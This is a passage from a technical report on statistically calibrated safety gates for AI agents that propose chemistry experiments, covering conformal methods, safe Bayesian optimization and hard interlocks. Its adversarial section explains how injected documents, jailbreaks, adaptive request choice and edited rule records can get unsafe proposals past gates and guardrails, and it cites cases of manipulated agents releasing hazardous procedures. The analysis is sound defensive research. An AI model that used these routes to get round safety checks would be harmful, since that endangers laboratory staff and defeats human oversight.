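The laboratory examples in this section are hypothetical. Suppose a reaction runs at 60 °C with all the reagent added at once, in a mixture with a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kilogram per degree. The hazard model uses a heat of reaction of 100 kJ per mole, but the true value is 150. The agent starts at 0.5 moles per kilogram. The score is 60 + 0.5 × 100 / 2 = 85 °C and the true worst case is 97.5 °C, which is below the limit of 120 °C, so the proposal is safe. Higher concentrations give better yields, so the agent raises the concentration each round. At 0.9 moles per kilogram, the score is 105 °C, which passes the 108 °C gate from the running example, but the true worst case is 127.5 °C, which is above the limit.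 The hazard model underestimated the heat by a third from the start, but the error became dangerous only at higher concentrations.

Selection makes this worse. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues discuss the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Hazard estimates have the same problem when an agent can try again after a rejection. Suppose all of an agent's drafts for some request are unsafe, and the gate wrongly passes 10% of such drafts. If the agent submits up to ten independent drafts, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, whereas calibrating on one draft per request would give an estimate of 10%.

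Recalibrating on the campaign's own results does not restore exchangeability, because the earlier rounds used milder conditions than the next one will.

### One round of feedback

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift. Their example is protein design, in which an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then proposes a new one that the model predicts to be better. The data arise in three steps:

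1. The engineer draws n inputs independently from one distribution and measures an outcome for each.
2. These n cases together determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The engineer draws the next input from the new distribution. Its outcome depends on the input in the same way as before.

The likelihood-ratio weights in the previous section assume that nobody used the calibration cases to choose the new distribution. Here the calibration cases determine that distribution, so the weights have to account for the dependence. Fannjiang and colleagues consider swapping each calibration case with the new case, and calculate how likely the algorithm would then have been to choose the calibration case's input. Let v(x; D) be the probability of choosing x after seeing the dataset D, divided by the probability of x under the original distribution. The weight of calibration case i is v(Xᵢ; D), where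 D contains the new case and every calibration case except i. The weight of the new case is v(X; D), where D contains all n calibration cases.

For example, suppose an agent has a dilute and a concentrated version of a recipe. It flips a coin to choose the version for each of its first four experiments. The dilute version yields 40% and 45%, and the concentrated version yields 42% and 50%. For the fifth experiment, the agent has a 0.8 probability of choosing the version with the highest single yield so far. That is the concentrated version, and the agent chooses it.

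| Case | Choice probability after the swap | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dilute, 40% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dilute, 45% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Concentrated, 42% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Concentrated, 50% | 0.8 if the new yield is above 45%, otherwise 0.2 | 1.6 or 0.4 |
| New experiment, concentrated | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The weight in the fourth row depends on a yield that nobody knows yet, so the method tries every possible outcome for the new experiment, computes the weights for each, and keeps the outcomes consistent with the weighted cases. The new experiment has 29% or 36% of the total weight, compared with 20% if the five cases were exchangeable. At any error rate below 29%, the method cannot rule out any outcome.

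Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting sets contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α for any design algorithm that ignores the order of its data, provided the relation between input and outcome stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for the hazard of a fully specified procedure, unless residues from one experiment affect the next.

### Many rounds

A campaign repeats this loop, and each round depends on all the earlier ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that valid weights exist for any joint distribution with a density. The proof considers every order in which the n + 1 cases could have arrived. The weight of case i is the total probability of the orders that put case i last, divided by the total probability of all orders. If the cases are exchangeable, every order is equally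 likely, so each weight is 1/(n + 1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

The general formula is impractical because it requires the joint distribution, which is usually unknown, and covers every order of the cases, about 2.4 × 10^18 orders for 19 calibration cases and one new case. Both problems are smaller in a campaign. The unknown relation between input and outcome cancels, which leaves only the probabilities with which the agent chose its inputs. With n independent starting cases and t later rounds, the number of terms grows like (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t), which is about 52 million for 32 starting cases and five rounds. An approximation that uses only the last two rounds has 1,332 terms but loses the exact guarantee.

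Prinster and colleagues tested the approximation on a library of fluorescent proteins whose brightness had all been measured. The algorithm chose variants at random, with a probability that rose exponentially with predicted brightness. Over five rounds with a simple regression model, the two-round approximation kept coverage above the target, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method fell below it. With a neural network and ten rounds, approximations that used three or four rounds stayed on target, but their intervals were occasionally infinite. If a gate's temperature limit were infinite, it would have to send the proposal to a chemist. Limiting how strongly the algorithm could favor particular inputs kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

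These intervals are valid when the rule for choosing experiments is fixed. If the agent uses the intervals to choose its next rule, the guarantee no longer holds, because the weights don't account for that dependence.

### Conformal policy control

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses that last problem by calibrating the choice itself. A policy here is a probability distribution over actions for a given request, and in a laboratory each action would be a proposal. The procedure is:

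1. Take a reference policy π₀ whose true risk is at most α. Run it, and record each proposal and its loss.
2. Train an optimized policy π₁ by any method.
3. For a bound β, give each action the smaller of π₁ and β × π₀, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives the reference policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy.
4. Weight each calibration case by its probability under this constrained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Check whether (B × w_max + Σ wᵢLᵢ) / (w_max + Σ wᵢ) ≤ α, where B is the largest possible loss and w_max is the largest weight that any new proposal could have.
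5. Raise β from its smallest value until the check fails, and keep the last value that passed.
6. Draw proposals from the constrained policy by rejection sampling.

Suppose there are only two actions. The reference policy chooses them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the optimized policy with (0.2, 0.8). The first action is always safe, and the second is unsafe 30% of the time. With β = 0.5, the first action gets the smaller of 0.2 and 0.45, which is 0.2. The second gets the smaller of 0.8 and 0.05, which is 0.05. Dividing both by their sum, 0.25, gives probabilities of (0.8, 0.2), so the risk, ignoring calibration error, is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

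In practice the laboratory doesn't know the 30%. Suppose it ran the reference policy 100 times, taking the second action ten times with three unsafe results. At β = 0.5, each of those ten cases has a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2, and all 100 weights add up to 100. The left side of the check is (2 + 3 × 2) / 102 = 7.8%. For other values of β:

| β | Constrained policy | True risk | Left side of the check |
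| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | (0.90, 0.10) | 3% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.20) | 6% | 7.8% |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | 10% | 12.9% |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.50) | 15% | 19.0% |
| 8 | (0.20, 0.80) | 24% | 29.6% |

At α = 0.10, the largest β that passes is about 0.69. With this β, the agent takes the second action 26% of the time, and the true risk is 7.7%.

To draw from the constrained policy at β = 0.5, the laboratory can sample drafts from the reference policy and accept each with probability π₁ / (β × π₀), capped at 1. It accepts the first action with probability 0.2/0.45 = 44% and always accepts the second, so it needs two drafts per experiment on average. Sampling from the optimized policy also works, but needs four drafts per experiment on average. Rejected drafts use only computing time, because nobody runs them.

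### The guarantee and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that

risk ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε bounds the average relative change in β when the laboratory leaves out one case instead of another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and an average change of 5%, the bound is 14.5%. Small calibration sets can be quite unstable. In the two-action example, a fourth unsafe result among the ten would lower β from 0.69 to 0.51.

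This bound is more useful than the one for a gate with a non-monotone loss, because a small change in β changes the constrained policy's probabilities only slightly, regardless of the chemistry. But the theorem assumes exact weights, which again require sums over orderings. The working algorithm treats all earlier policies as one mixture and estimates w_max from samples, so the experiments below do not use the exact procedure the theorem covers.

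The calibration check also limits how far the agent can move from the reference policy. Suppose none of the n calibration cases is unsafe and the weights add up to about n. The check then requires w_max to be at most αn / (1 − α). With 199 cases and α = 0.01, this limit is 2.0, so no proposal may become more than about twice as likely as under the reference policy. With 1,000 cases, the limit is about ten. To try something the reference policy almost never proposes, the agent will have to move toward it over several rounds and gather labels along the way.

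### The two policy experiments

In the first experiment, a regression model chose which records to learn from in three public datasets, on robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. It favored records for which its predictions were most uncertain. Prinster and colleagues added an artificial constraint that made records likely to be infeasible if they departed from the main pattern in the data. The model tended to choose these records. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target, α = 0.2, while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without risk control.

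The second experiment is closer to the case of a language model that proposes experiments. The task was to improve sequences of 32 symbols on a synthetic test function that imitates biomolecular design. The reference policy was a language model with 14 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that Prinster and colleagues had trained on improvements found by a conventional search. In later rounds, they trained the model further on feedback about its own sequences. The share of infeasible sequences followed the chosen tolerance when control was applied, but quickly rose above 80% without it.

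Control also slightly improved the best sequences found, but only at tolerances above 0.6. Such high tolerances are reasonable when an infeasible sequence only wastes an evaluation, but a laboratory would not accept a policy under which 60% of experiments may be unsafe. These results are no reason to expect better yields at a tolerance of 1%. In a supplementary test on a two-dimensional optimization problem with α = 0.4, the method kept violations well below the limit and did about as well as an uncontrolled optimizer, or slightly better. None of these tests involved chemical hazards or an agent with tools.

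### What a chemistry agent would need

The method requires a reference policy with a known risk. Candidates include random choices from a list of tested recipes and a language model trained on procedures that chemists have approved. Training on approved procedures doesn't make the model's own proposals safe, so the laboratory would still have to test a sample of them. As calculated earlier, it would need 299 tests with no unsafe result to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%.

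The reference policy must also give some probability to everything the optimized policy might propose. If it only chooses from a fixed list of recipes, a new recipe has zero probability under it and therefore an infinite likelihood ratio. To avoid this, the laboratory could replace 1% of the reference policy's choices with proposals from the optimized policy. That adds at most one percentage point of risk, which is the whole tolerance at α = 0.01.

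The second requirement is that the laboratory can compute the probability of each proposal under both policies. Open models allow this, but many commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities, or return them only for a few likely tokens. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final text is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it. The laboratory can avoid this sum by treating the complete transcript, including the reasoning and tool calls, as the action. The probabilities of the tools' responses then cancel in the ratio if both policies use the same tools. But this requires access to the full transcript, and ratios for long texts vary enormously. Clipping bounds the weights, but it also causes more drafts to be rejected and keeps the policy close to the reference.

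Kim, Zecchin and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about conventional optimizers in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction*. An earlier conformal method for Bayesian optimization needed likelihood ratios between past and future choices. These were hard to obtain, so the method's coverage guarantee was only approximate in practice.

In a simpler design, the language model would write a fixed set of recipes before the campaign, and ordinary software would choose among them with known probabilities. The Liverpool campaign's list of 25 components is close to such a set. A standard Bayesian optimizer would need a small change because it always picks the highest-ranked option, which gives every other option a probability of zero.

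Finally, the requests must keep coming from the same distribution. In a campaign, the prompt usually contains the results so far, so it changes every round. The laboratory can treat these results as part of the policy instead of the request, but it must then compute the probability of every stored proposal under the current prompt. If the chemist changes the goal halfway through, the request itself changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

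### Adjusting the limit after every result

Online conformal methods need neither likelihood ratios nor exchangeability. They adjust a limit after each result so that the error rate comes out right over time. The original version is adaptive conformal inference, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) by Gibbs and Candès. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyze a form that updates the threshold directly:

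q_next = q + η × (e − α)

Here e is 1 if the last outcome exceeded its limit and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. If all conformal scores and the starting value of q lie between 0 and B, the number of failures in T experiments differs from αT by at most (B + η) / η. This holds for every sequence of data, including one that an adversary has chosen.

In the temperature-limit example from the first section, let q start at 24 degrees, with α = 0.1 and a step size of η = 10. Each failure raises q by 9 degrees and each success lowers it by 1. Suppose no shortfall exceeds 100 degrees, with negative shortfalls counted as zero. After T experiments, the number of failures can differ from αT by at most (100 + 10)/10 = 11. There can therefore be at most 31 failures in 200 experiments (15.5%) and at most 121 in 1,100 (11%). A larger step tightens this bound but makes the limit change more after each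 result.

The bound also sets a minimum number of errors. In 1,100 experiments, at least 99 temperatures must exceed their reported limits. After a long series of successes, the method keeps lowering q until failures occur, because its target error rate is exactly 10%. A temperature above its reported limit doesn't necessarily make an experiment unsafe, but if a gate relies on these limits, good results will gradually make it more permissive.

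Gui and colleagues show that controlling the long-run rate very tightly makes the limits for individual experiments less accurate, even when the data are exchangeable. A perfectly calibrated limit with α = 0.1 fails on average 100 times in 1,000 experiments, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A method that must keep the count closer to 100 has to deliberately make some limits too loose or too strict. They prove that a method can keep the count within order √T of its target over T experiments on any data and still match split conformal prediction's rate of error on exchangeable data. Any tighter constraint reduces accuracy. Their algorithm uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the count would otherwise leave the permitted range.

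Later methods adapt faster but keep the same kind of guarantee. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter periods, but this guarantees coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with the method's setting. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recomputes past predictions as new data arrive, and its coverage theorem holds only as the number of experiments goes to infinity. In the 2024 active-learning test by Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, adaptive conformal inference fell below its target coverage, while the multi-round weights did not.

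### Safe Bayesian optimization

Safe Bayesian optimization applies this idea to the choice of experiments. The standard method, SafeOpt, models the safety margin of each setting with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. It permits a setting only if

predicted margin − κ × uncertainty ≥ 0

and expands the permitted region as results come in. (The literature writes β for κ.) SafeOpt can guarantee with high probability that no experiment is unsafe, but only if the true margin is a smooth function of a known type and the user knows a bound on its complexity. A chemist rarely knows this for a new reaction, since decomposition can set in abruptly.

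*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops these assumptions and accepts a nonzero rate of unsafe experiments. The method keeps a running total A of excess violations. After each experiment, A changes by η × (e − a), where e is 1 if the experiment was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and a is slightly below the tolerance α. κ increases with A, and once A reaches 1, κ becomes infinite and the optimizer may use only settings known to be safe at the start. This ensures that at most a fraction α of the T experiments is unsafe, for any safety function.

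For 200 experiments with α = 0.05, η = 1 and A starting at 0, the formula gives a = 8/199, about 0.04. Two unsafe experiments in a row raise A to 1.92, and the optimizer then has to repeat known safe settings for 23 experiments before it can explore again. With η = 0.2, six unsafe experiments in a row can occur before the fallback starts. Starting A at 0 also sets κ to 0, so the optimizer begins with no safety margin and uses the model's prediction as is. Starting A at 0.9 instead gives κ = 1.64.

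If the safety measurement is noisy, the method counts an experiment as unsafe unless the measured margin exceeds a buffer. For 200 experiments and 90% confidence, Gaussian noise requires a buffer of about 3.3 standard deviations, or about 10 degrees if the calorimetry error is 3 degrees.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to constraints of the form "not much worse than the standard procedure". Nobody observes what the standard procedure would have produced in the same experiment, so the paper uses split conformal prediction to set an upper limit for it, with error rate ε. To allow for these errors, the optimizer uses the stricter tolerance (α − ε) / (1 − ε), which is about 0.04 for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. With four such upper limits, the tolerance falls to about 0.01.

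Avery and colleagues tested their method on a chemical reaction simulator, using a conventional optimizer rather than a language model to choose the temperature and pH. The violation rate stayed below the limit, while ordinary Bayesian optimization went far above it. The test included feedback between experiments, but its constraint compared product quality with that of a standard recipe. Avery and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on the probability of a violation at each step. However, their proof relies on a result by Zhang and colleagues that limits only the average over the whole campaign, so the per-step claim does not follow.

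Both methods search over numerical settings and need at least one setting known to be safe. They could suit a system like La Agente Óptima, where an optimizer picks most of the conditions within fixed ranges, but not a language model that writes a new procedure each time.

### Early accidents

A limit on the long-run rate does not restrict when the failures happen. In the online example above, q starts at 24 degrees and rises above 100 only after nine failures, so the first nine experiments could all exceed their limits. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* describes its bound as nearly tight for the worst case right after the start. In a campaign of 200 experiments with a 5% limit, safe Bayesian optimization may produce its first unsafe experiment on the first day.

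Averaging over time makes sense for failures that later successes can compensate for, such as wasted evaluations and poor yields. But if the third experiment bursts the vessel, the campaign ends with a violation rate of one in three, without the 197 experiments that were supposed to lower it. The online methods also detect a hazard only through failures, so they become more conservative only after an accident. Avery and colleagues themselves warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses.

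Conformal policy control is better in this respect because its bound applies to every round, including the first. With α = 0.01 and a negligible stability term, the first proposal has at most a 1% chance of being unsafe. The risk still adds up over a campaign, as it does with any per-proposal limit.

A laboratory can make early failures harmless by testing each new proposal with calorimetry on a few milligrams of material before running it at full scale. An unsafe proposal then wastes only a calorimetry test, and 5% is a reasonable long-run limit on wasted tests. But because the calorimetry protects the laboratory, the conformal method only saves it some work.

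## Adversarial prompts and limits that do not depend on the prompt

The new cases discussed so far differed from the calibration set because of ordinary work or because an agent was looking for better results. Someone may also choose the input to get an unsafe proposal past the gate. That person could be a user, or the writer of a document, database entry or message that the agent reads.

### An average offers no protection against a chosen input

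In a constructed example, a laboratory's chemists send 10,000 different requests, all equally often. For 100 of them, the proposer always writes an unsafe proposal that the gate accepts, and for the other 9,900 it never does. The risk is 1%, so the system meets a tolerance of 1%. But anyone who sends one of the 100 requests gets an unsafe proposal past the gate every time. Someone who doesn't know which requests these are, and picks at random, needs 100 attempts on average.

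The total variation bound leads to the same conclusion. If an attacker sends only those 100 requests, the new distribution is at a distance of 0.99 from the old one, so the bound on the risk is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.

A useful bound is possible if something limits how much an attacker can favor particular requests. If no request is more than M times as likely under attack as in ordinary use, its contribution to the risk grows at most M-fold, so the risk is at most M × α. This holds even if the attacker has studied the gate. With M = 10, a laboratory could keep the risk under attack at or below 1% by calibrating at α = 0.001, which takes at least 999 cases. But nothing in a normal system prevents an attacker from sending the same one of the 10,000 requests every time, which makes M = 10,000.

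Changing the text around a request can also manipulate a model, even when the request stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that misleading context cut coverage from the calibrated 90% to 74% when small open models answered multiple-choice questions. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that manipulated chemistry and materials agents released complete hazardous procedures in 25.6% of simulated runs, and in 9.2% to 22.5% with the defenses tested.

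### Reweighting against an opponent who reacts

Likelihood-ratio weighting corrects for a new mix of requests if that mix is known and stays the same, but an attacker can change the mix after seeing the correction.

Suppose a laboratory has 199 calibration requests, 100 of type A and 99 of type B. It estimates that 90% of manipulated requests are type A, so it weights each A case by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each B case by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For a new B request, the weights total 200, including 0.2 for the new request itself. At α = 0.05, the weighted count of unsafe accepted proposals in the calibration set may therefore reach 0.05 × 200 − 0.2 = 9.8. If all of these proposals come from B requests, unsafe proposals may be accepted for 49 of the 99. An attacker who switches to type B could then succeed about half the time. The laboratory can update its weights again, but the attacker can also switch again.

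Hu and Su point out that the correction fails under either definition of the input. If the input is the request alone, it hasn't changed, so every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing. If the input also includes the misleading context, the weights require a ratio between two distributions, one of which the attacker can replace at any time. More data would not help, because there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

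Recalibrating on the misleading context restored 90% coverage in their tests, but it also made the prediction sets larger. The system acted alone only when the set contained a single answer, so after recalibration it acted alone on only 3.6% of items, compared with 9.2% under the original calibration with the same context and 44.6% with no misleading context. A laboratory that recalibrates this way also has to know in advance what the misleading context will look like.

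### Worst-case risk control

If the laboratory can list everything an attacker might change, it can calibrate for the worst item on the list. In the conformal risk control paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each case's loss by

worst-case loss at t = the highest loss at t over all permitted changes to the case

and then apply the usual rule. A stricter gate still never increases this loss, so the theorem holds. The attacker may look at the gate and the request before choosing a change, and the expected loss is still at most α.

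For example, suppose an attacker can slip one of two misleading documents into the agent's search results. The laboratory runs each of its 199 calibration requests three times, once without a misleading document and once with each of the two. At a gate of 100 °C it counts the unsafe proposals that pass:

| Condition | Unsafe proposals accepted | (1 + count) / 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No misleading document | 6 | 3.5% |
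| First document | 8 | 4.5% |
| Second document | 9 | 5.0% |
| Whichever is worst for each request | 15 | 8.0% |

Each condition meets a 5% tolerance when taken separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this weaker requirement, which covers an attacker who picks one document in advance and always uses it. The last row covers an attacker who picks the more effective document for each request. It does not meet the tolerance, so the gate has to be lower than 100 °C.

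Instead of full exchangeability, the method assumes that the underlying requests are exchangeable with the calibration requests and that the attacker makes only the listed changes. It therefore suits a laboratory whose own chemists write the requests and where an attacker controls only a document. It does not protect against a user who writes the whole request, because the bound is still an average over requests. If the attacker can also repeat a request until the proposer writes something dangerous, the list should include those repetitions.

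Labeling takes the most work. Three versions of 199 requests produce 597 proposals, although those that score above every gate under consideration need no test. If the list of changes is long, the laboratory can only search for bad ones, and if it misses the worst, the calculated loss is too low and the bound no longer holds. The original example concerns images, where the class of changes can be "no pixel changes by more than a set amount". Text has no such natural measure of the size of a change. Deleting "dropwise" is a small edit that greatly changes the hazard, while rewriting a whole paragraph may have no effect.

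The laboratory needs no new labels in the special case where an attacker can lower the hazard score by at most 10 degrees without changing the proposal itself. An unsafe proposal that would score 108 °C without the attack could then score 98 °C, so the worst-case loss at any threshold equals the ordinary loss at a threshold 10 degrees higher. The laboratory only has to move its gate from 108 °C to 98 °C. This limit on the attacker is plausible if the hazard model is a formula with one input from an untrusted source, but hard to justify if it is a language model that reads free text.

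### Smoothing certificates

Many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, can stop working after small changes to the prompt. Smoothing defenses rely on this. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A program labels each response harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns a response that has the majority label.

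The original certificate for this defense assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the hostile text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two old 7-billion-parameter models and found that the success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. Their certificate assumes only that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε. One altered copy is therefore harmless with probability at least

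a = (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the changed characters fall in the hostile text)

and the defense succeeds with probability at least P( Binomial(N, a) ≥ N/2 ).

In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them hostile, and the defense changes 24. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the chance that at least six changes fall in the hostile text is 97.8%, so a is 92.9%. The formula then gives a success probability of 98.6% for three copies and more than 99.99% for the ten copies that Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest.

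The gain from voting seems overstated. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from the average success rate of known attacks, but the formula requires a limit that holds for the specific attack being used. If 5% of attacks survive every alteration and the others survive none, the average is 5%. The vote then fails on that 5% of attacks no matter how many copies it uses, and an attacker would choose those attacks.

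The certificate assumes this fragility instead of exchangeability, and it also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. The fitted success rate used to derive k = 6 levels off at about 1.3%, so no choice of k would support ε = 0.01. The defense also requires N model calls for every request. In chemistry, changing 10% of the characters in a request will often change a quantity. If "10 mL" becomes "70 mL", the defense has created a new hazard. The vote also depends on a program that recognizes harmful responses, which may not exist for an unfamiliar reaction.

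### Detecting unfamiliar jailbreak sources

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use conformal p-values to recognize when attacks come from a method that the defender hasn't seen. Their detector works on a stream of attack prompts:

1. For each known source, collect calibration prompts and measure how far each one's internal representation in the model lies from the typical prompt of that source.
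2. For a new prompt, let p be the fraction of calibration prompts, counting the new one, that lie at least as far away. Do this for every known source.
3. Average −log p over the last ten prompts, separately for each source. The average is around 1 for the true source and higher for the others.
4. Take the lowest of these averages. Raise an alarm if it stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

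Because the detector uses the lowest average, an alarm requires evidence against every known source. If the last ten prompts all have p = 0.05 for one source and p = 0.02 for another, the averages are 3.0 and 3.9, and the detector uses 3.0.

The method assumes that each segment of the stream consists of independent prompts from a single source, and that nobody adjusts the detector after calibration. Detection also requires the new source to differ from every known one by some margin. Qian and colleagues prove that the chance of missing a new source falls exponentially with the window length, but the constants are large. With ten known sources, 99 calibration prompts per source and a margin of 1 above the threshold, their formula requires a window of 61 prompts for a 90% chance of detection.

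In the tests, the source changed halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. The detector with a ten-prompt window caught 45.8% of the changes to an unseen source, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream caught 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When Qian and colleagues added the detectors to two existing guardrails, the combined systems blocked 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. But they also sent 8 to 16 points more of the prompts in those streams for review.

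For a laboratory, the delay is a more serious problem than the extra reviews. When the source changes, the short-window detector needs 12 new prompts before its decision depends only on the new source. An attacker who succeeds on the first prompt, or who alternates between sources, may cause an unsafe experiment to be run before the detector raises an alarm. The detector also requires access to the model's internal representations, which commercial interfaces don't normally expose.

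### What C-SafeGen certifies

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) offers a certificate for the text that a language model produces with a guardrail, a second model that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. The guardrail checks each statement as the language model completes it. If the estimated probability is too high, the system discards that statement and generates another.

Calibration runs the system on a sample of prompts and averages the guardrail's unsafety scores. Standard inequalities then give an upper limit on the true average with confidence 1 − δ. With 200 prompts, an average score of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.093. Kang and colleagues state the theorem as a limit on the score of a single response, but the inequalities in their proof apply to averages, so the certificate covers only the average.

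This average is of the guardrail's scores, not of actual harm. Suppose 20% of an agent's drafts are unsafe, and the guardrail gives a score of zero to a tenth of those and to all safe drafts. The system keeps drafting until a draft scores zero. Among the drafts it releases, the unsafe share is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80) = 2.4%. Their average score is zero, however, and with 200 calibration prompts the certified upper bound on risk is 1.5%. Repeated drafting widens this gap because it selects responses whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

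The certificate also makes the usual assumption that new prompts come from the same process as the calibration prompts. Kang and colleagues tested it on two collections of harmful requests, with attacks generated by one fixed method, and the average scores stayed below the certified limits. This result doesn't cover attackers who use a different method. A laboratory could replace the guardrail's scores with calorimetry labels to certify real hazards, but it would still need the assumption about the prompts.

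### Hard limits outside the model

If a heater cannot exceed 100 °C, no prompt can make it do so. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes how to build an automated laboratory around such limits. Each limit is an inequality on measured quantities such as temperature, pressure, the contents of each vessel and the robot's position. Software separate from the language model blocks any command that would violate an inequality.

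For quantities that change continuously, the framework uses control barrier functions. A barrier function h is positive in safe conditions and zero at the limit, and the controller keeps h from falling faster than γ × h, where γ is a chosen rate. In the running example, the worst-case temperature is T + 50c, where T is the current temperature and c is the unreacted reagent in moles per kilogram. With a limit of 120 °C, the barrier function is

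h = 120 − (T + 50c)

If cooling holds T at 60 °C, the requirement becomes a limit on the feed rate:

feed rate ≤ reaction rate + γ × (1.2 − c)

Suppose γ is 1 per hour, c is 1.0, and the reaction consumes 0.5 moles of reagent per kilogram per hour. The pump may add reagent at a rate of at most 0.7 in the same units. If the agent's proposed rate is 2, the controller supplies 0.7, the closest permitted value. Once c reaches 1.2, the pump can add reagent no faster than the reaction consumes it.

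This protection depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to set the limit. If the true heat of reaction is 150 kJ per mole instead of 100, the controller still allows 1.2 moles per kilogram to accumulate, and the worst-case temperature is 60 + 1.2 × 75 = 150 °C. The limit also fails if the temperature sensor or the pump is faulty, or if a robot pours the reagent from a bottle instead of using the pump.

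In *Safe-SDL*, the system reserves the equipment, simulates the whole operation, and tests the predicted path against the limits before sending commands to the hardware. In one case, an agent proposed injecting all of a catalyst at once, and the simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C. The system rejected the command, and the agent's revised plan added the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. One case doesn't establish how often such checks succeed, and *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that simulations of new reactions may need conservative assumptions until someone measures the heat release. Rupture disks and relief valves still provide protection if all the software fails, because they open under pressure.

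*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained language model to translate safety rules from manuals into a fixed format that records the type of hazard, the substances, the actions and the response. While the robot is running, ordinary software with no language model checks every action against these rules and passes, changes or blocks it. For example, it blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach.

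All tests took place in simulation. In the most informative one, Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios:

| Source of the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios flagged (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 54 | 4 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |

The 54 were all the unsafe scenarios that the format could express. Every version missed the other 16, which required kinds of monitoring that the system doesn't have, including tracking of exothermic reactions, the main hazard in this report's running example. In a separate pouring test with a poorly trained robot controller, the full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode, but Yang and colleagues counted violations with the same compiled rules, so hazards outside the rules would not appear in either figure. The paper also reports a drop in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, but this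 compares an untrained rule translator with the full one, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a guard.

Rules like these hold for any prompt only if the attacker can't change the records they rely on. If someone registers a bottle of bleach as water, the compatibility rule will allow a transfer it should block. An agent that can edit the rules or the list of vessel contents can also bypass the check.

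Equipment failures differ from failures of a calibrated gate because the attacker usually can't choose when they occur. Suppose an interlock, a device that cuts off the feed when cooling stops, fails independently in one of every 100 emergencies. An attacker who causes one emergency has a 1% chance of success, whatever the prompt. Over 100 emergencies, the chance of at least one failure rises to 63%, so the laboratory should stop a campaign after the first emergency. A second interlock that fails independently of the first reduces the 63% to about 1%, but their failures are not independent if they share a sensor or a power supply.

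### A gate behind the limits

Hard limits don't cover hazards that nobody encoded, but a calibrated gate can reduce how often those hazards get through in ordinary use. The laboratory applies the limits first and gives a calibration case a loss of 1 only if an unsafe proposal passes both the limits and the gate. The limits are a fixed rule applied to every proposal, so the cases remain exchangeable and the usual theorem applies.

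Suppose the hard limits stop five of the ten lowest-scoring unsafe proposals in the running example, those at 88, 95, 99, 104 and 107 °C, for instance because they involve incompatible reagents that the hazard model overlooked. That leaves the ones at 82, 91, 97, 102 and 109 °C, so the gate can be higher at the same tolerance:

| Tolerance α | Unsafe proposals allowed through | Gate alone | Gate behind hard limits |
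| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010 | 1 | 87 °C | 90 °C |
| 0.015 | 2 | 90 °C | 96 °C |
| 0.020 | 3 | 94 °C | 101 °C |
| 0.025 | 4 | 96 °C | 108 °C |

At 108 °C, the combination meets a tolerance half as large as the one the gate met alone. The laboratory has to check that the limits stop those five proposals, since a written rule that doesn't trigger would make the count too low.

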